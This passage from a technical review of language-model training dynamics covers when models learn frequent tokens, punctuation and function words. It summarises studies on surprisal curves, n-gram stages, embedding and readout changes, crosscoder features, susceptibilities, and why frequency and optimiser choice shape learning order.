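The point at which a word counts as learned also depends on how the halfway mark is defined. Chang and Bergen considered using the midpoint of the fitted S-curve, but the best fit for "for" started at about 157,000 bits, when chance was 14.9, which put the midpoint less than a billionth of a step into training. They avoided this problem by measuring from chance instead. Moving the cutoff anywhere from 10% to 90% left the direction of nearly all the effects unchanged, although it would change when individual words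 count as learned.

### From single tokens to longer sequences

The surprisal curves also show that, early in training, the surprisal of many words moved towards the value that their frequency alone would give, even when this made the prediction worse. For example, "lollipop" is so rare that its frequency-only surprisal is above chance, and its surprisal rose before it fell.

To check whether the same thing happened across the whole vocabulary, Chang and Bergen compared the model's output with simple reference distributions. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

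KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log₂(P(v)/Q(v))

where P is the reference distribution, Q is the model's, and the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two are identical. One reference was the *unigram* distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency. Another was the *bigram* distribution, which for GPT-2 gives the frequency of each token after the one before it.

All four models first approached the unigram distribution. They then moved away from it while continuing to approach the bigram distribution, and later moved away from the bigram distribution too. The first approach to the bigram distribution is weak evidence that the models were learning about token pairs, because learning token frequencies alone brings a model closer to both distributions. The continued approach after they had left the unigram distribution is much better evidence. The transformers started with random position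 vectors, so they had no built-in preference for neighbouring tokens. This order therefore probably comes from the task or the text.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the sequence to runs of five tokens. They trained GPT-2 five times, each time with different starting weights and a different text order. The models' surprisals were closest to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and later were closest to those of models based on two, three, four and five tokens, in that order.

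The text they generated fits this picture. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". The first figure exaggerates how sure the model was, because the researchers generated text with a setting that favours likely tokens. (With a sampling temperature of 0.3, a token that is twice as likely as another comes up ten times as often.)

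The order also holds in models other than GPT-2. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV. In every group of models, the match with short sequences peaked before the match with longer ones. Three designs trained on the same text in the same order made predictions that correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

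A word's frequency, its probability given the words just before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. This doesn't show that the models compute these three quantities, since a better method of prediction would often give similar results. The test set consisted of words, so it offers no direct evidence about commas.

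Step numbers from different studies are hard to compare. One step covered about 33,000 tokens in the five GPT-2 runs and 16 times as many in the models that Michaelov and colleagues trained. The order of the stages is therefore more informative than the step at which each occurs.

### Punctuation: learned early, often forgotten

Averaging over a word's occurrences hides the difference between, for example, a comma that is easy to predict and one that is hard to predict. Chang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of one million tokens in context, using 222 checkpoints per run. These curves rise and fall too much to fit an S-shape, so the researchers used a flexible curve made of 25 short segments and recorded when it first passed the halfway mark between chance and its lowest point.

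They then used a linear regression to predict each token's age of acquisition, adding one predictor at a time. Token frequency explained 76.3% of the variance. Four other predictors added almost nothing: the token's probability after the previous four tokens, the length of the context, how common the words in that context were, and the variety of contexts in which the token appears. Part of speech added 1.4 percentage points.

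That small number means that word class adds little to a prediction of the date once we know the frequency. Word class could still have a larger role, because frequency entered the regression first and any variation that both could explain was attributed to frequency. That shared variation could be large, since function words and punctuation are nearly all frequent.

The remaining differences between classes are still interesting. These are the regression coefficients after accounting for the other predictors, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful:

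| | Age of acquisition | Final surprisal | Forgetting | Variability across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | −0.25 | −1.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Determiners | −0.23 | −0.41 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Verbs | −0.17 | −0.64 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | −0.11 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Nouns | −0.07 | −1.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Pronouns | −0.06 | −1.13 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Prepositions | 0.01 | −0.75 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

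The model learns punctuation early, even for its frequency, and its final surprisal on punctuation is low. If the ages are in powers of ten, as in the paper's plots, a preposition takes about 1.8 times as many steps to learn as a punctuation mark with the same values on the other predictors. Among function words, the model learns determiners nearly as early as punctuation, but it learns prepositions later than nouns.

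Forgetting here means the total amount by which a token's fitted surprisal curve rises during training. Punctuation and determiners both show more forgetting than otherwise similar tokens. Frequent tokens show less forgetting overall, so a comma could show more than its frequency would suggest and still show less than a typical rare noun.

For commas, some forgetting may be progress. In the unigram stage, the model gives a comma a probability of 5% everywhere. Later it learns that commas are unlikely in certain contexts and lowers the probability there to, say, 1%. If a comma does appear in one of those contexts, its surprisal rises from 4.3 to 6.6 bits, which counts as 2.3 bits of forgetting. Chang and colleagues point out that forgetting in their sense needn't mean a worse model, but they did not test this explanation for punctuation.

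An early age of acquisition can also be misleading when the model never learns the token. Suppose a token's surprisal falls from 15.6 to 15.0 bits and then climbs again. The halfway mark is 15.3 bits, so the token appears to be learned almost immediately. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that had some of the earliest ages of acquisition but were very unlikely after the preceding words. For 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%.

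### Do separate runs agree?

The learning curves were very repeatable across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. The order of learning therefore depends little on the starting weights or the order of the training text.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured agreement by computing the KL divergence between the predictions of different training runs. They used five runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Up to about step 16, all the models gave nearly uniform predictions. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions approached the unigram distribution and became more alike. The models then began to use context, and their predictions diverged until about step 2,000, after which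 the larger models slowly became more alike again.

Agreement between the models stayed fairly high when the next token was frequent. When it was rare, the models agreed less at the end of training than before it. They had agreed before training because all their predictions were close to uniform. The models also agreed more on function words than on content words.

This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that function words tend to vary more across runs. Part of the explanation is that Chang and colleagues controlled for frequency first. However, Fehlauer and colleagues also ran a regression on several properties together, and it supported their main results. The measures also differ. Chang and colleagues compared the surprisal of the actual next token over all of training, while Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities of all tokens at each checkpoint, on a much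 smaller sample of 4,662 tokens. Both studies find that frequent tokens are more stable, but it remains unclear whether grammatical role adds to that stability.

### Other tests of what a model has learned

Chiang, Huang and Lee had already found in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020) that a model learned function words before content words. They trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that learns by filling in hidden words, and tested how well it could reconstruct visible tokens from its output vectors and predict hidden ones. ALBERT learned to reconstruct determiners and prepositions first, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns. It learned to predict hidden tokens in a similar order, but more slowly.

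Reconstruction is the easier task because the token is in the input and the model only has to preserve its identity. Chiang and colleagues also divided each class's accuracy by its final accuracy, so a class that the model never predicts well can still appear to be learned quickly. They grouped tokens by part of speech alone, so frequency could explain much of the order. Later work supports their finding that verbs are learned before nouns better than it supports their finding that prepositions are learned early. In GPT-2, verbs were learned before nouns even after allowing for frequency, while prepositions were learned last of the classes in the table above.

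Researchers average a word's surprisal only over places where the word occurs, so the average doesn't reveal when a model gives the word too much probability elsewhere. For example, a model in the unigram stage gives a comma a probability of 5% even right after "the", where a comma almost never belongs.

*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) therefore also measures each word's surprisal in 100 contexts where a different word came next. Some of its measures compare the model's probabilities with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model used as a stand-in for the right answer. Some of the resulting curves both rise and fall, so the paper replaces the halfway mark with the point where a curve settles.

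High-frequency words and function words generally still came first, but most pairs of measures gave learning dates that were weakly or negatively correlated. In GPT-2 models trained on about 600 million words, frequency explained 61% of the variation in learning dates when the researchers used contexts where the word belonged, but only 6% when they used contexts where it didn't. In the second kind of context, all eight words they examined closely had similar, late dates.

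Frequent words may still have an advantage when the model learns where they don't belong. Frequency, concreteness, word length, sentence length and word class together explained only 8% of the variation in when the model learned this, so much of that variation may be noise. Still, Ficarra and colleagues give a good reason not to treat an early drop in surprisal as full knowledge of a word. Their words came from a children's vocabulary list, so nobody has yet run this test on the comma.

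### Groups of words before individual words

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, used 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 to test whether a model memorises facts about individual words before it generalises, as the sequence from unigrams to bigrams might suggest. They gave the model sentence openings such as "Toby accordingly goes to the" and compared its predictions after different verbs. The model should predict recipients after verbs of giving and places after verbs of motion.

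The model's predictions separated verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "walk" about 50 steps before they began to differ between verbs within a group. If the model had learned verb by verb, "give" and "sell" should at first have differed about as much as "give" and "walk". For two other groups, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", differences between and within groups began together. A comparison based on counting which words occur near each verb showed the opposite order, with differences between individual verbs appearing first.

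The 50-step lead may partly reflect the choice of tests. Jian and Manning detected differences between groups with a rank-based test, which can pick up a small but consistent shift. They detected differences within a group from a visible rise in the average divergence. The safer conclusion is that group-level behaviour appears no later than word-specific behaviour.

The model also learned different constructions at different times. It distinguished verbs that need an object from verbs that don't before step 100, the verb groups after step 100, and relative clauses at around steps 950 to 1,900. Jian and Manning acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of frequency from a preference for abstract categories.

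Distance could also explain this order. In "The truck hadn't fallen", the verb is the last word, so even bigram statistics would help. In "goes to the", the verb is three words back. For relative clauses, the word that distinguishes the published examples is even further back, and the type with the longer gap was learned later. This order therefore looks much like the progression from short sequences to longer ones, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without constructions matched for distance and frequency.

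A researcher could use the same method to check whether a model first learns that some punctuation mark is likely at the end of a clause, and only later learns whether it should be a comma or a full stop. The predictions would show only the latest point in training by which the model had learned each distinction, since hidden states can contain a distinction before the outputs reflect it.

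## The order seen inside the model: weights and activations across checkpoints

A model's weights and hidden states can change well before its predictions do, or keep changing long after its predictions look settled. Researchers can track the weights and hidden states across checkpoints. The embedding table is the easiest place to start because studying it doesn't require running any text through the model.

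### When embedding rows settle

The coordinates of an embedding row mean little by themselves, but researchers can compare the distances between rows with other information about words. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, did this with *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience. They made one list of the distances between every pair of words at one checkpoint and a second list from another source, such as people's ratings of how similar the words are. They then compared the lists using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank all the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the lists are unrelated.

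The analysis covered 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. In Pythia, agreement with human similarity ratings nearly reached its final level within the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. Agreement with grammatical groupings, such as parts of speech and classes of verbs, peaked at about 15% of training and then settled slightly lower. In OLMo, agreement with parts of speech rose sharply until a similar point and kept rising afterwards instead of peaking.

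By the end of training, Pythia's embedding rows captured similarity between words that can replace each other ("car" and "truck") much better than relatedness between words that merely occur together ("car" and "road"), with correlations of 0.56 and 0.21. The correlations for the older GloVe vectors were 0.59 and 0.50. Co-occurrence alone therefore brought words much less close together in Pythia's embedding table, whereas it did draw words together in the bag-of-words networks.

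Papadimitriou and Prince split the 1,000 most common words by frequency into ten bands of 100 and compared each band's distances at every checkpoint with its distances at the final checkpoint. The top 100 words settled clearly faster than even the next 100. Function words, which here include punctuation and numerals, also settled faster than nouns, verbs and other content words. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether frequency or grammatical function is responsible.

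In most of the less frequent bands, distances at step 0 also still correlated with final distances, so these bands kept a trace of their random starting points. Only the top 100 words lost this trace completely. Papadimitriou and Prince suggest that only frequent words receive enough updates to reshape their rows.

The number of updates probably doesn't fully explain the result for these words. An embedding row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the batch, but a Pythia batch has about two million tokens, so even the thousandth most common English word should appear in it at least 100 times. All ten bands therefore get gradients at every step. A gradient averaged over 100,000 commas is less noisy than one averaged over 100 uses of a rarer word, which could let the comma's row settle sooner.

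The optimiser may also explain their finding that frequent words change less per occurrence. Because Adam rescales updates, 100,000 commas in a batch may move the comma's row about as far as 100 uses of another word move that word's row. The comma's row would then move about a thousand times less per occurrence.

The frequency test does not cover the long tail of the vocabulary, because its least frequent words are still among the 1,000 most common. It also compares words only within their own band, so it would miss a band that kept its internal distances while moving relative to everything else. This seems to happen, since distances in the table agreed more and more closely with differences in frequency rank throughout training. Between step 20,000 and the end, the pairs that moved furthest apart were mostly common words and word fragments, such as "of" and "teasp". The pairs that moved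 closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "redshift" and "redshifts".

### Following one feature through training

Hidden states are harder to follow than embedding rows because their feature directions are unknown. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on every checkpoint would give each one its own list of features, with no reliable way to match them. A *crosscoder* solves this by fitting one set of features to all the checkpoints at once:

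f = σ(Σₜ Eₜhₜ + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜf + bₜ

Here hₜ is the hidden state at checkpoint t for the same position in the same text, and ĥₜ is its reconstruction. The encoders Eₜ combine the hidden states from all checkpoints into one shared list of feature values f, and σ keeps most of these values at zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder Dₜ, so a feature can have a different direction at each checkpoint. The length of a feature's decoder vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If a feature is absent at step 64, the sparsity penalty pushes the length of its vector there towards zero.

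In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Most of the features they found followed one of two patterns. Some, including features for specific tokens, existed at step 0, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000, and most of them lasted.

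A feature for the comma can exist before the model has learned anything, as in the random networks of Heap and colleagues. The first checkpoint where a single-token feature appears is therefore a poor estimate of when the model learned that token.

Token frequencies seem to explain why the loss falls so quickly before most features have formed. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model's predictions came close to the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the lowest values that these frequencies alone allow. They conclude that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase.

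I think this describes what they measured well, but a crosscoder is badly suited to detecting the first kind of learning. A model that predicts only from overall token frequencies needs the same final hidden state at every position. The bias bₜ absorbs this constant, so it never shows up as a feature. Predicting from token pairs requires only the identity of the current token, which the features present at step 0 already supply. The model could learn common pairs by turning those features towards suitable readout rows. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, but they did not test whether this improved the prediction of pairs.

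Ge and colleagues also computed total feature capacity, using a formula equivalent to that of Scherlis and colleagues. The total fell and then rose around the same turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. With 768 dimensions and 98,304 features, that is an average of about 0.005 of a dimension per feature. They suggest that the initial features were squeezed together to make room for new ones. The total was lower in the larger model, probably because its crosscoder had fewer features, so the total depends partly on the crosscoder used. The published totals do not show whether frequent tokens kept more capacity than rare ones.

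After step 1,000, simpler features tended to come first. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that detect repeated text or depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When a language model rated 100 randomly chosen features for complexity, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of peak strength, so complexity accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing.

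### From particular tokens to grammar

A feature's strength in the hidden state doesn't show whether the model uses it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "is" and "are". They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of that effect at each of three checkpoints by the total for all three.

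These are some of their features for Pythia-1B, with checkpoints labelled by the number of tokens seen in training:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word part "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word part "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
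| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features mostly detect particular tokens or word parts, while later ones respond to grammatical groups. The pattern was similar in OLMo-1B, where new grammatical features kept appearing long after accuracy had levelled off.

The preposition row shows that this feature had almost no effect on agreement until late in training, but the model may have recognised prepositions earlier. In "the keys to the cabinet", the preposition signals that the next noun is probably not the subject, and the model could have detected "to" long before it used "to" in this way. Bayazit and colleagues labelled by hand only the features with the largest effects on agreement, so their examples don't cover everything the model had learned.

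Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. At the earliest checkpoint they compared, after 6 billion tokens, the features that worked across languages were detectors for punctuation and other separators. Many others, such as one for main verbs, worked in only one language. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that punctuation is easier to generalise because many languages share the same marks. One feature for ellipses, question marks and exclamation marks had its entire measured effect at this first checkpoint. But another feature, which fired most strongly at the start of a clause after punctuation, had an effect spread fairly evenly over all three checkpoints.

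### The readout has its own schedule

Every prediction passes through the readout table, which is itself changing during training. If h is the final hidden state and w is a token's readout row, the change in that token's logit between two checkpoints is

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The logit can rise because the hidden state changed, because the row changed, or because both did. Surprisal alone can't separate these causes.

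A change in the rows alone can make a model seem to learn subject-verb agreement, even if its hidden states stay the same. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state encodes the subject's number, so that plural subjects give (1, 0.5) and singular ones give (−1, 0.5). If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0, −1), the logit difference is −0.5 for both subjects, and the model always prefers "is". On a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, it scores 50%, no better than guessing. If training then changes the difference between the rows to (1, −1), the logit difference becomes 0.5 for plural subjects and −1.5 for singular ones, so every answer is correct.

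In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues tracked the readout itself by fitting one dictionary to 32 checkpoints at once. As in *Sparse Readout Prism*, they rebuilt readout rows from a small number of shared directions. The method is much like a crosscoder over hidden states, but it uses each token's row instead of each position in a text, so it needs only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary. The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance in the rows of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B.

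To find when the readout changed most, He and colleagues combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the dictionary's directions turned and how much their lengths changed. The combined score is high only when several kinds of change happen together. They compared it with scores computed after shifting each measure separately in time, so that any changes that had happened together no longer lined up.

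In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The peak was clear in the 160-million and 1-billion-parameter models (p = 0.005 in each) and less clear in the 6.9-billion-parameter one (p = 0.04). Dictionary settings made little difference, since the peak fell in the same window for 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries. In OLMo-2-7B the score peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but chance could explain that peak (p = 0.12), so it is only weak evidence of a similar pattern.

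Simple measures that use no dictionary place the largest change in the Pythia readout slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512. The exact window depends on how change is defined, but it is early by all the measures.

The readout rows also became organised by meaning at about this time. He and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could identify 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from these rows in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87% by the end of training. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, and 33 of them had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Token frequency predicted some of the categories early on, but from step 512 the rows predicted categories better than frequency, word length and similar properties combined.

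### Present in the hidden state, missing from the output

To separate what a hidden state contains from what the model outputs, He and colleagues measured agreement in three ways at each checkpoint. They checked the model's own answers, trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from the final hidden state, and replaced the readout table with tables from other checkpoints.

By step 512, the probe for Pythia-6.9B was close to perfect on simple sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", while the model's answers were still at chance. Probes trained only on the words of the prompt, or on random numbers, stayed near chance. The hidden state therefore contained information about whether the subject was singular or plural before the output reflected it.

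None of the readout tables from intermediate checkpoints did better than chance on the step-512 hidden states either, so slow learning in the readout rows alone doesn't explain this gap. A probe can use whichever direction best separates singular from plural subjects, but the model can use only the difference between two particular rows. The hidden states may also have to change before that difference works.

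Next-token prediction gives better evidence that the readout itself lagged behind the hidden states. When He and colleagues combined Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 with the readout from step 1,000, the loss fell by 1.50 nats per token on Wikipedia text in nine languages. With hidden states from step 512, it fell by 0.15 nats. A later readout still did better in a control that rotated one table to match the other as closely as possible.

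That control did undermine another result. Applying the final readout table to hidden states from step 1,000 raised agreement accuracy in Pythia-1B from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 57% once the researchers rotated that table to match the early one. A better score from a later table can therefore depend on how its coordinates line up with those of the early table.

### Changing the speed of the readout

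He and colleagues then changed the readout's learning speed directly. They trained four 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the learning rate of the readout table. For each model, they found the training step at which each dictionary feature was strongest and took the median of those steps.

They also measured how long the hidden states stayed ahead of the outputs. They divided tokens into four frequency classes, each making up about a quarter of the text, and compared how well a probe on the hidden states and the model's top prediction identified the next token's class.

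| Learning rate of the readout | Median feature peak | Gap closed by | Loss after 0.27 billion tokens, compared with the normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one quarter of normal | step 128 | step 2,048 | 0.88 nats higher |
| normal | step 64 | step 1,024 | – |
| four times normal | step 32 | step 1,024 | 1.20 nats lower |

A faster readout developed earlier and greatly improved early predictions, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. A fourth run halved the warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises, and this did not move the median peak. Researchers could therefore date the same ability differently in two of these models because of a training setting that hardly affects the finished model.

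Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A model that has learned only token frequencies always ranks a token from the most frequent class first. It could start giving rare tokens more probability in the right places without ranking any of them first, and the scoring would not capture the improvement. But the scoring was the same in all the runs, so it doesn't explain why a slower readout had a larger gap.

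He and colleagues trained each model only once, and the readout held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The checkpoints were also widely spaced, so the dates of the peaks are approximate. Changing the readout's speed also changes the gradients that reach the rest of the network, so the hidden states differed across the three runs too. The experiment is good evidence that readout speed can shift these dates, but the size of the shift in a large model is unknown.

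Dates for frequent tokens are especially prone to this problem. The model can get the comma past its halfway mark by learning that commas are common, without learning where they belong. It can do this by adjusting readout rows and a constant part of the hidden state. The comma's early date may therefore mostly reflect how fast the readout learned token frequencies.

The problem could also distort the measured order of learning. If hidden states encode a rare word before its readout row is trained well enough to predict it, surprisal will date that word too late. The delay may be shorter for common words because their rows receive more direct training. He and colleagues did not compare the delay between frequent and rare tokens. Training a probe for each of several hundred tokens and comparing the results with the usual surprisal curves would show whether the order is the same in the hidden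 states.

### Measuring which heads a token depends on

Another group of studies asks which parts of the model a particular prediction depends on. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure called *susceptibility*. They make many small random changes to the weights of one attention head, favouring changes that do little harm overall. For each change, they record the loss on ordinary text and the loss on one chosen token in its context. The susceptibility is

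χ = −Cov(change in overall loss, token's loss − overall loss)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

For example, suppose three changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on a certain comma by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The comma's extra loss is then 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Its covariance with the overall change is about 0.013, and the susceptibility is the negative of this, about −0.013. Damage to this head raises the loss on the comma more than it raises the overall loss, which suggests that the head helps to predict the comma. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict, perhaps because it raises the probability of a different continuation.

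Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked susceptibilities during the training of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. Each token in context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head. Tokens with similar lists depend on the heads in similar ways. They plotted these lists with UMAP, which draws points with many coordinates on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together.

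The strongest pattern by far was whether the heads as a whole favoured or opposed a token, which accounted for 99% of the variance at step 900 and 95% at the end of training. Word boundaries were part of this pattern. Tokens that begin a word made up 30% of the most extreme 1% at the favoured end, and tokens that end a word moved towards the opposite end during training. The published results do not show that word boundaries are themselves the strongest pattern.

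Earlier work divided this model's training into five stages. During the first, which ended at step 900, tokens of different types were mostly mixed together. The second and third stages lasted until about step 9,000 and brought rapid changes in how the heads responded to each type. The fourth ended at step 17,500. During the third and fourth stages, the model formed its *induction circuit*, a group of heads that detects repeated text and predicts that it will continue as before. The last stage lasted until the end of training, at about step 50,000.

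### Spaces that the model learns to count

Spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and line breaks) changed more visibly than any other type apart from repeated text. At first they were spread evenly through the plot. Their average susceptibilities began to fall around step 1,000. By step 9,000, a group of them had separated from everything else, and nearly all of this group followed other spacing tokens. By the end of training, the group was ordered by how many spacing tokens came immediately before each one, from a few to several hundred.

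Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learns to tell spaces apart and count them, though they don't know how. UMAP can distort distances, but averages of the original susceptibilities also changed steadily with the number of preceding spaces. Three more models, trained from different starting weights, developed a similar overall structure. All four were tiny and had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, which splits off spaces more often than usual. It is unclear whether larger models do the same.

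A model can predict spaces accurately long before it can count them. Suppose a program's indentation always consists of eight separate space tokens. A model that looks only at the previous token can learn that a space follows a space seven times out of eight. Its surprisal at each of the seven later spaces is 0.19 bits, so by this measure it has learned spaces almost perfectly, and counting could save at most 0.19 bits on each. Counting matters more at the first token after the indentation, where the same model loses 3 bits because it gives the run only a one-in-eight chance of ending. A researcher who averaged surprisal over spaces alone would miss most of the benefit of counting.

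Wang and colleagues did not publish surprisal curves for spacing tokens, so the claim that these tokens are learned early rests on other models, in which punctuation and other frequent tokens were. Commas in Pythia allow a similar comparison. The model's predictions approached token frequencies by step 256, which was enough to take the comma past its halfway mark, but the main reorganisation of its readout came after step 512. A model that learns a structural token early may therefore still change how it represents or predicts that token.

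Part of the reason is that one punctuation mark can have many uses. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context from Pythia-14M and found 510 groups that they could interpret. About half of these matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, so the two methods partly confirm each other. Full stops fell into separate groups for decimal points, abbreviations such as "U.S." and the ends of mathematical statements. Slashes in dates were separate from slashes used for division, and commas in lists of email addresses formed their own group. Gordon and colleagues studied finished models, but the same grouping could be used to find when a model learns each use. A single date for the full stop would hide the difference if the model learned to end an ordinary sentence thousands of steps before it learned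 to place a decimal point.

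## Why frequent and structural tokens come first: explanations and their tests

Language models learn commas and common function words early. These tokens are frequent, they organise sentences, and they may have cleaner directions than other tokens. Any of these properties could explain why they are learned early.

### How often each readout row gets pulled

Frequency is the obvious candidate, because it determines how much practice a token's readout row gets. The loss on one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token y that came next. In terms of the logits zᵥ = ⟨wᵥ, h⟩, this is

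L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A small increase in zᵥ changes the second term by pᵥ times that increase. It changes the first term only if v is the token that came next, and then by −1 times the increase. Because zᵥ is the dot product of wᵥ and h, the gradient on the readout row is

∂L/∂wᵥ = (pᵥ − 1)h, if v came next

∂L/∂wᵥ = pᵥh, for every other token

Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, which produces the pulls and pushes behind the drift of readout rows.

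In the earlier example of an untrained model and a million tokens of text, a token with a frequency of 0.05 gets 50,000 pulls, which far outweigh the pushes. A token with a frequency of 0.00001 gets only 10 pulls of size almost 1, against pushes that add up to 20. Its logit falls at first, as it should, because the untrained model gave the token a probability twice its true frequency.

Embedding rows, by contrast, receive a gradient only when their own token occurs, which happens 50,000 times for the common token and 10 times for the rare one.

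Pulls add up only if they point in similar directions. The hidden states before 50,000 commas differ a lot, but if they share a component, the pulls along it accumulate while the parts specific to each context partly cancel. A model can therefore learn a comma's overall frequency first.

### Plain gradient descent leaves rare tokens behind

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, unlike Adam, doesn't rescale the updates. They split the vocabulary by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

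To test whether skewed frequencies were the cause, the researchers created the same skew in images. Ordinary gradient descent and Adam both learned to classify handwritten digits almost perfectly. The researchers then added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping barcodes on existing images, so that the new classes made up half the data. Adam made progress on the new classes, but gradient descent made almost none. The gap remained when every step used all the data, so it wasn't caused by rare classes being absent from some batches. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

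Gradient descent learns frequent tokens first in a simplified case where each token has its own weight and its share of the loss is proportional to its frequency π. One step of size α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − απ. If the most common token has a frequency of 0.05, a step size of 20 removes its error in one step, and much larger steps make training unstable. At that step size, the error for a token with a frequency of 0.00001 falls by only 0.02% per step and takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

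Kunstner and colleagues analyze a model in which every example of a class is identical and different classes have perpendicular inputs. They prove that under gradient descent, the loss on class k falls as 1/(πₖt), where t is training time, so the rare token in the example would take 5,000 times as long as the common one to reach the same loss. *Sign descent*, a common stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so frequency doesn't affect its step size. With this method, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

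The proof assumes that each token has the same context each time it occurs. If all examples were perpendicular to one another, gradient descent would learn them at the same speed, however skewed the token frequencies were. Frequency therefore speeds up learning only to the extent that a token's occurrences have something in common.

### Frequent inputs as well as frequent outputs

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that predicts the next token from the current one with a table of weights and squared error. After t steps of size η, the error in the row for current token i has shrunk by a factor of

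(1 − ηπᵢ)ᵗ

Here πᵢ is the frequency of the *current* token. Gradient descent therefore learns what follows "the" long before it learns what follows "zebra", because it sees many more examples. Within each row, it learns common and rare next tokens at the same relative speed, so this model doesn't explain why "the" is learned early as a next token. A softmax model is different, because each logit's gradient also depends on the probabilities of all the other tokens.

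Skewed token frequencies also mean that larger vocabularies take more steps to train. Under Zipf's law, a tenfold larger vocabulary needs about eight times as many steps of gradient descent to reach 10% of the starting error, but only about three times as many steps of sign descent. Kunstner and Bach found similar scaling on real web text with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens. Sign descent's advantage depends on the heavy tail, and gradient descent scales better when frequencies fall more steeply.

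### Why Adam doesn't remove the order

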